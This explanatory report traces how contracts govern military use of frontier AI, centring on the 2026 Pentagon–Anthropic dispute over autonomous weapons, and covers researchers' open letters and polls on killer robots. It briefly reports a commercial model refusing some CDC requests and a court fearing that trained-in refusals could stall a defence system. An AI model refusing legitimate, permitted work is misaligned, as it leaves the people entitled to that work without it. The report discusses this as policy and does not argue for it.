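Civilian AI rules mostly exclude the military, so what an army may do with a frontier model depends largely on its contract with the model's developer. These contracts bring the issues of autonomous weapons and frontier AI together. The biggest dispute came in 2026, when the US government blacklisted the AI company Anthropic after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model in fully autonomous weapons.

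### Google's pledge on weapons

An earlier dispute concerned much simpler software. In 2017 the Defense Department began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Early the next year Google employees learned that their company was working on it. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

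Maven was a decision-support system, since people still chose the targets. Even so, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founding members, organised a letter from academics in support of the staff.

Google then published a list of applications for which it would not design or deploy AI. The list included weapons mainly meant to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. The pledge was wider than the campaign's demands in one respect, because it covered weapons under full human control. But it restricted only applications, so Google could still make its general models as capable as it was able to.

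In February 2025 Google dropped the list. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. No law had required the pledge, so Google could abandon it on its own. Maven had continued without Google, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among the military AI systems that the United States has deployed.

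### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department knew this when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

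That autumn the department told Anthropic to replace all its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander would have good reason to object to that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting any part in operational decisions. He wrote in *Where things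 stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

The department's distrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court file identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

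Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply goods the government considers essential. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He refused on 26 February.

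### The blacklisting and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

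Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The law at issue in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk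 being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

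On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that only two limits remained in dispute, and RedState reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

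### What other companies accepted

Other developers took the work, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, those contracts allow any lawful use, including in any autonomous weapon that American law permits.

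OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor on a bad day, and later apologised for the memo's tone.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Google's staff had got their own company to give up a contract in 2018, but these employees were defending a rival's limits in court while their own employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

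The dispute did Anthropic little visible commercial harm. Harris and Cho note that its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, so the $200 million agreement was a small part of its business, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the blacklisting. Another company might conclude that it could refuse without serious financial harm. But Hegseth's original boycott would have covered every firm that works for the military, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, a risk that a smaller developer might not take.

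### Reliability or the laws of war?

The companies' arguments differed from the campaign's. In his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not mention humanitarian law or meaningful human control. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

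Like the campaign's earliest argument, this objection would no longer apply if the machines became accurate enough. Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight these weapons cannot match the "critical judgment" of trained troops, a point closer to the campaign's view. But he thought the necessary guardrails were missing "today", whereas the campaign's argument from dignity does not depend on the state of the technology.

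Amodei's limit was also narrower than the campaign's proposed treaty. He objected to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and called partially autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, vital to democracy. The treaty would prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, even under human control. On surveillance, Amodei did argue from principle, writing that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. But that limit protected only people in the United States, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence work, whereas humanitarian law protects civilians whatever their nationality.

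The Pentagon, like Britain in 2013, relied on existing law, since it demanded that contracts allow every lawful use. The clearest way the campaign could affect frontier AI companies is through a treaty that binds the United States. If the treaty prohibited a type of autonomous weapon, a contract for all lawful uses would no longer permit that type, and a supplier would not need its own clause to exclude it. But the United States has resisted binding rules, and such a treaty would restrict only what its forces do with a model.

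The campaign may have helped make fully autonomous weapons a familiar category that a company could name in a contract and expect the public to understand. But the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have credited the campaign.

### Limits on use and limits on development

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have slowed the development of frontier AI. The company did not offer to stop making Claude more capable, and the Pentagon did not ask it to. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a stronger model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. If the Pentagon had accepted both exceptions, it could have used each new version to plan strikes, as long as a person selected the targets.

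Judge Lin described three ways in which Anthropic restricts its models. It trains them to behave in certain ways, runs software in the commercial version that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy. The military limits on weapons and surveillance depended on that agreement alone, because Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and might never have found out if officers had broken the terms.

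Contract terms are even weaker when a developer lets people download its model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama alongside ChatBIT, a chatbot that the Chinese military has demonstrated. Both are based on Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes for download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but when reports about ChatBIT appeared in late 2024, Meta could do little except call the use unauthorised. Within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

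A limit trained into the model is harder to ignore, and it worried the Washington court more. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked out a solution.

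A dispute that began partly over autonomous weapons has made one kind of frontier safeguard legally riskier. Training a model to refuse is one of the main ways companies try to stop it from helping an amateur make a pathogen. Under the ruling, a defence secretary can treat such training as manipulation and, if he considers it a risk to national security, exclude the supplier. The ruling covers only government purchasing, so it does not forbid any safeguard, but a company that wants military customers now has a reason to train fewer refusals into the version it sells them.

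### Who supported Anthropic, and whether any law followed

According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included civil liberties groups, former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, investors and AI policy organisations such as the Institute for Progress. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute were not among the parties named up to late August. They may have supported Anthropic in other ways, and a treaty coalition has little to add to a case about American procurement law. Still, the campaign did not join people who work on AI policy in court in the most prominent dispute so far over a frontier model and autonomous weapons.

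Warnings about frontier AI also helped the Pentagon's side. In November, a think tank allied with Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon that cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If these systems are so dangerous, a government can reasonably ask why a private company should set the terms for their use.

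The two rulings have not settled any question about autonomous weapons. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Neither court held that a company may insist on limits and keep its contract. Harris and Cho wrote after the September ruling that Congress was still weighing its oversight.

On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The episode showed that officials can quickly restrict a commercial model under export law. But the order limited access by nationality and contained no rule about weapons or human control.

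### Commercial interests and controls on weaponisation

Researchers who study both subjects tend to see them as separate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want special rules for weapons that use modern AI, describe the humanitarian demand for meaningful human control and the concern about long-term existential risk as distinct approaches to oversight. They think both raise valid concerns but neither covers in enough detail how deployed systems fail, for example when commanders defer to faulty planning advice.

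Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that attention to frontier models has weakened American controls on AI weapons. The United States has restricted exports of powerful chips since 2022, and in January 2025 it extended the controls to advanced models, treating the computing power needed to train a model as a sign of danger. Officials never defined the "weaponisation" they wanted to prevent. The new administration withdrew the 2025 rules within four months, after the industry complained, citing burdens on business and diplomacy. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell high-end chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think that if officials had clearly defined weaponisation, they would have had to explain why the danger had passed.

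The timing supports them, but it doesn't show that a definition would have made much difference, because a new president who wanted to sell chips could have changed the definition too.

Their evidence on weapons is stronger. They report that Ukraine's forces run targeting software on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, the same product that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones, and that the software's models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Limits based on computing power would not affect these weapons, and neither would a refusal by Anthropic or Google to sell a frontier model for them.

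Gupta and Reddie propose a definition that would cover both subjects. It counts AI as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm, or if it has the ability to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. They base the definition on humanitarian law, but the ability criterion goes further than that law. A commercial model that could design a new pathogen would count as weaponised even if no one had connected it to a weapon or sold it to an army.

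The definition also includes systems that give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could describe a good translation program. Regulators would have to narrow the definition before using it, and the companies that sell frontier models to the Pentagon would have a strong interest in how they narrowed it.

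## Did researchers carry their letters and pledges from weapons to frontier AI?

In July 2015 more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In March 2023 some of them signed another calling for a pause in training the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute hosted both letters. The pathway view predicts this kind of continuity, but these people would also have signed both letters if they had worried about both dangers all along.

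### Letters and pledges on weapons

The 2015 letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it on 28 July at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, as Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories.

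Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) eventually had 34,378 signatories, but anyone could sign, so the total measures publicity as much as expert opinion. An earlier count, in a copy published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), included 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among 20,171 signatories.

The signatories wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs, until terrorists and dictators had them too. They also worried that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. Although they used the campaign's phrase "meaningful human control", they did not make its main argument, that machines would break the laws of war. They accepted that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians.

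The next year the parties to the CCW agreed to set up the GGE. Its first meeting was due to begin on 21 August 2017 but was cancelled because several states had not paid their UN contributions. Walsh had collected signatures from the founders of robotics and AI companies for a second letter, which came out on 21 August. The number of signatories rose from 116 to 126 within days, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*.

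The founders offered governments technical advice and implored them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Fortune (2017) noted that their press release called for a ban but the letter was more cautious. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, said that using AI in such weapons offended his sense of ethics and would harm AI's good applications. The GGE held its first meeting that November. The campaign had hoped that states would start negotiating a ban by the end of 2018, but they did not.

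In April 2018 about 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that the university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The boycott was much smaller than either open letter, but it got a quick result because the researchers could withhold something the university wanted.

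That July, at the same conference series in Stockholm, the institute launched a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did. More than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). Earlier letters had asked governments to act. This was the first time the signatories had committed themselves, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

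The pledge included no monitoring, and it has not kept its best-known signatories away from military work. In 2025 Hassabis helped explain why Google had dropped its list of forbidden AI applications. Google and Musk's company xAI now supply the Pentagon, probably on terms that allow any lawful use. This doesn't prove that anyone has broken the pledge, which covers only weapons that kill without a human decision, but an outsider could not easily tell if someone had.

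### The letters on frontier AI

The institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besides the six-month pause, the signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, and there are now 31,810. None of the leading laboratories paused.

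Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a shorter statement. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Getting the heads of three leading laboratories to sign largely achieved that, but they did not promise to do anything by signing.

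On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 134,000 people have since signed.

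Russell, who had wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder. The condition resembles the approval a drug company needs before it can sell a medicine, but drug regulators know how to run a trial. Nobody has an agreed method for showing that a superintelligent system would be safe, so the proposal would work as a ban until someone finds one.

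### How the wording changed

| Text | Who or what is in danger | Who must act | What should stop | Precedents and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Populations, ethnic groups, AI's reputation | Nobody named, though a ban implies states | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Treaties on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space, blinding lasers |
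| 2017 letter | Innocent populations | Parties to the CCW | An arms race in these weapons | None |
| 2018 pledge | Every country and individual | The signatories, and governments | Making, trading and using lethal autonomous weapons | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as a contrast |
| March 2023 letter | Jobs, truthful information, control of civilisation | AI laboratories, then governments | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Human cloning, changes to inherited genes, gain-of-function research, eugenics |
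| May 2023 statement | Humanity | Nobody named | Nothing named | Pandemics and nuclear war, as risks of similar importance |
| October 2025 statement | Livelihoods, freedom, dignity, human survival | Nobody named | Developing superintelligence, until two conditions hold | None |

The letters differ most in the precedents they cite. In 2015 the signatories wrote that chemists, biologists and physicists had supported treaties against weapons based on their own sciences. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cites limits on biological research and its uses, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more infectious or dangerous to study it.

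The institute did not cite its work on autonomous weapons, although one might have expected it to on the pathway view. By 2023 there was still no treaty to cite. Biology was also a closer match for frontier AI, because a ban on human cloning restrains researchers who do not think they are making a weapon. The institute could have chosen the biological examples even if the weapons talks had succeeded.

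The argument about competition did carry over. The 2015 signatories warned against starting a "military AI arms race", and the 2018 pledge warned that a single group acting alone could set one off. In the 2023 pause letter, the competitors were AI laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". Competition had been the researchers' own main argument in 2015, whereas the campaign relied more on the laws of war and the protection of civilians. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the pause letter.

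The word "delegated" appears in both the 2018 pledge and the pause letter. The pledge's signatories agreed that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. The pause letter's signatories thought that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They objected to some people deciding for everyone else, which is closer to an argument about democracy than to the campaign's argument about human dignity.

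The researchers' interests also shifted from favoring limits to opposing them. In 2015 they could oppose the weapons partly to protect AI research from a public backlash. Most of them had no interest in building weapons, so a ban would have had little effect on their work. In 2023 the signatories wanted to stop the research itself.

### Who signed both?

Nine of the first 20 individuals named in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* also appear among the roughly 110 prominent signatories printed with the pause letter or the 50 names displayed with the extinction statement. The 20 are mostly well-known people.

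| Where the 20 pledge signatories appear in 2023 | Names |
|---|---|
| Both lists | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Pause letter only | Elon Musk, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark |
| Extinction statement only | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Neither list | Eleven others, including Jeff Dean, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Toby Walsh and Meredith Whittaker |

Nine is a minimum, because both 2023 lists show only selected signatories, and some of the others may have signed without being listed. At least 22 of the roughly 110 prominent signatories of the pause letter, and 10 of the 50 on the extinction statement, had signed at least one of the weapons texts, or about a fifth of each group.

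These figures don't show that signing a weapons text made anyone more likely to sign later ones. Organisers look for famous AI researchers, so any two such lists will overlap. A proper test would compare signatories of the weapons texts with equally prominent researchers who had not signed them, and no such study is known.

The comparison does suggest that people were less willing to sign when signing would restrict their own work. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind. In 2023 Hassabis and Legg were still there, and Suleyman ran another AI company, Inflection. All three signed the 2018 pledge and an extinction statement that required nothing of them, but none appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which would have stopped their own work. Musk is a partial exception, since he signed the pause letter but announced xAI less than four months later.

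LeCun was running AI research at Facebook, now Meta, when he signed the 2015 letter. In May 2023 The Decoder noted that he and Meta were missing from the extinction statement. He had publicly rejected the pause letter's premise, and he thinks fears that AI will wipe out humanity are badly mistaken. He saw no conflict between opposing a weapon and opposing limits on the general technology.

Whittaker signed the 2018 pledge while she was helping to lead protests at Google. She too has criticised the warnings about extinction, arguing instead that they distract people from the harm technology companies already do and the power they already have. So some supporters of a weapons ban have rejected the later texts because they trusted AI more than the signatories did, and others because they trusted AI companies less.

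### Belfield's study

Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), wrote the most direct account of how these kinds of activism fit together. It covers the activism of what he called the AI community, which included campaigners as well as researchers and engineers, from 2013 to 2019. It begins with the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which he called "a key moment of epistemic community formation". An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want similar policies, such as the scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

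He grouped the activism under three headings: weapons, ethics and safety, and employees organising against their own companies, as Google's staff did over Project Maven. He thought the community had been persuasive because AI was new and uncertain, because its members could reach decision-makers, and because they got involved before governments had settled their views. He thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns at the same stage.

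Employees also had power because companies could not easily replace AI specialists, and were paying those with little industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Belfield argued that employees could therefore block military work that managers and the government wanted.

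His study supports the pathway view less strongly than the phrase about community formation suggests. It drew on published accounts and anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats, and it did not test whether people who began with the weapons issue went on to work on AI safety. Its section on safety starts with a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which it does not trace to the campaign. Some of the members he describes could have belonged to the community without the campaign.

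Belfield was unsure whether AI workers would stay scarce and whether they would stay united. They have since divided over frontier AI, as the disagreement between LeCun and his former allies shows. Employees' efforts to block military work have mostly failed, now that Google and several of its rivals have agreed to supply the Pentagon. Belfield had warned that people who wanted an accommodation with the armed forces might prove more united than those who didn't.

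Some of the power he described has moved to employers. Google's staff had to pressure the company to leave Project Maven, but in 2026 Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon's terms.

### One institute, two campaigns

Belfield identified the Future of Life Institute as the coordinator of the international open letters. The institute was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, and has worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. It hosted or organised all the weapons texts and two of the three on frontier AI, which makes it the clearest institutional link between the two causes.

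The Future of Life Institute was still campaigning on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI in 2026. In September it joined six governments, the ICRC and others in sponsoring a forum in New York, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre, demanded that every country require AI companies to get a license before they develop and release their systems, and hold executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

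The institute's timing was similar in November. On the 18th, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing about the Review Conference's agenda, it published a statement by public figures condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement. Three days later, Tegmark urged states to take autonomous weapons "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", according to the Future of Life Institute.

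The two campaigns share staff and leaders but seldom connect their arguments in public. Aguirre once called a weapons treaty a dry run for governing more general AI. In Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, he instead points to how governments regulate "every other industry", and his demands do not mention a weapons treaty. Tegmark's November statement on weapons does not mention frontier models. This may be sensible campaigning, since a diplomat negotiating a weapons protocol has no authority to license AI companies.

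Tegmark connected the two subjects in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wanted lawmakers to write the company's "red lines" into law, so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. That would have limited how the armed forces could use a frontier model, but not how capable the model could become.

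There is little sign that the institute's demands on frontier AI have made governments reluctant to work with it on weapons. Six governments co-sponsored the New York forum with it in the same month that it called for a halt to some AI development. This is weak evidence against the worry, raised by Aguirre's critics, that asking for one set of rules reduces the goodwill needed for the other, at least among governments that already want a treaty.

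### Which concern came first?

Several of the people who signed both kinds of text were already concerned about general AI before the weapons letter. Six months earlier, in January 2015, the Puerto Rico conference led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, along with a research agenda. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. The Future of Life Institute published both letters, so it already had experience collecting signatures when the weapons letter came out.

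Supporters of this earlier cause then signed the weapons letter. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports that the signatories included the centre's co-founders, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell. All five had joined a centre devoted to dangers that could end civilisation before they called for the ban. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The most likely explanation is that they were worried about AI in general, including weapons.

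The influence may therefore have run from the researchers to the campaign. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the 2015 letter as "swelling the ranks" of its movement, and the institute's 2018 pledge directed readers to the campaign's website. Disarmament organisations gained famous scientists who could tell diplomats that the weapons were feasible. Stephen Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, signed the 2015 letter, but his name is not on the selected lists from 2023.

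Hinton and Bengio don't fit this explanation as well. Both signed the 2017 letter but became leading voices on extinction only in 2023. The weapons work could have contributed by making them more willing to speak in public, but they have attributed their change of mind mainly to how quickly language models improved. Bengio's stated reasons in 2017 were his sense of ethics and the good applications of AI, and he compared the weapons with biological, chemical and nuclear ones rather than with a machine that might escape control.

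If work on autonomous weapons led people to support limits on frontier AI, the likeliest examples are those who worked on weapons first. Angela Kane was the UN's high representative for disarmament when the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons began, and she signed the extinction statement in 2023. Peter Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, signed the pause letter. The order fits, but one cannot tell from their signatures whether the weapons work changed their minds about frontier AI. Asaro is a philosopher of technology, and Kane had spent years on nuclear weapons, so either could have reached the same view in another way.

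## Does public opposition to killer robots extend to AI in general?

Campaigners often cite opinion polls as evidence that the public wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. If people oppose these weapons because they distrust powerful AI, the campaign may also have built support for limits on frontier AI. If they mainly object to machines that kill, their opposition is less likely to extend to AI systems such as chatbots.

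### What the campaign's polls asked

The campaign's best-known figure comes from an online Ipsos poll conducted for Human Rights Watch in late 2018. Of 18,795 adults in 26 countries, 61 per cent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*, 2019).

Participants first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". The wording is fairly neutral and avoids the term "killer robots". But the question doesn't mention AI and covers only use in war, so the answers are weak evidence of views on developing the technology.

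Ipsos asked the same question about fully autonomous weapons in three rounds. Opposition rose from 56 per cent in January 2017, before the film *Slaughterbots* came out, to 61 per cent in late 2018. It was still 61 per cent across 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives 62 per cent for the last round, apparently from a slightly smaller sample.) The film may have contributed to the rise, but nobody asked people whether they had seen it.

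Opposition varied widely between countries. In 2018, 78 per cent of Turks and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed the weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Israelis were evenly split, and half of Indians supported them. In ten of the countries, including India, Turkey, China and Russia, the sample represented richer, better-connected people rather than the whole population. Public opposition has not decided policy even on the weapons themselves. Turkey's government has rejected a binding instrument, and South Korea's did so in 2018.

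In a 2019 YouGov poll for the campaign, almost three-quarters of respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that 13 per cent thought their country should not support a ban.

People's reasons for opposing killer robots help show whether their opposition might extend to other AI. Of those opposed in 2018, 66 per cent agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 per cent worried about technical failures. Only 21 per cent thought the weapons would be illegal, although the campaign has argued mainly from the laws of war. The most common objection doesn't apply to training a general-purpose model, but worries about accountability and failure could apply more easily.

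### How easily opinions change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. He asked some people a plain question about the weapons and gave others extra information, such as that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Of those asked the plain question, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Support rose when people read about the advantages. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that it was too early to claim that the weapons violated the "public conscience" in the Martens clause. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the percentages may not match those for all Americans.

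Rivals' actions also seem to affect public opinion. In *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz says that people's moral qualms go away once adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons. His remark does not quantify the effect.

Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, thought he was measuring the wrong thing. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she objected that he had told people only about the weapons' advantages and had not asked anyone to imagine them malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also argued that conscience is what restrains people when an action would benefit them, so asking them to assume the benefits doesn't measure it. When she let people explain their views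 in their own words, supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, even though the weapons are supposed to protect them.

Horowitz replied that he had deliberately presented the weapons' advantages. Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, so Horowitz wanted to know whether they would stay opposed after hearing the arguments a government would make. He expected bad news about the weapons to increase opposition, and he pointed out that most people know little about the subject and may not have a settled opinion.

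Carpenter is probably right about the Martens clause, which concerns what people think is moral. But Horowitz's results are more relevant to whether the campaign could have built lasting support for limits on AI. Governments and companies that oppose limits on frontier models can also argue that rival countries are building them. If that argument weakens opposition to a machine designed to kill, it would probably be at least as effective against limits on a model with everyday uses such as writing software and translating contracts.

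### Science fiction and the name "killer robots"

Critics have accused the campaign of frightening people with a name out of science fiction. If they were right, the fear might spread to other AI, since films about murderous robots are usually also about machines escaping human control.

In her 2013 survey, Carpenter asked 500 Americans about autonomous weapons in dry military language and another 500 about "lethal robots" and "killer robots" to test whether the wording changed their answers. She wrote on Duck of Minerva that the answers were almost the same, and a majority in both groups supported a campaign for a ban.

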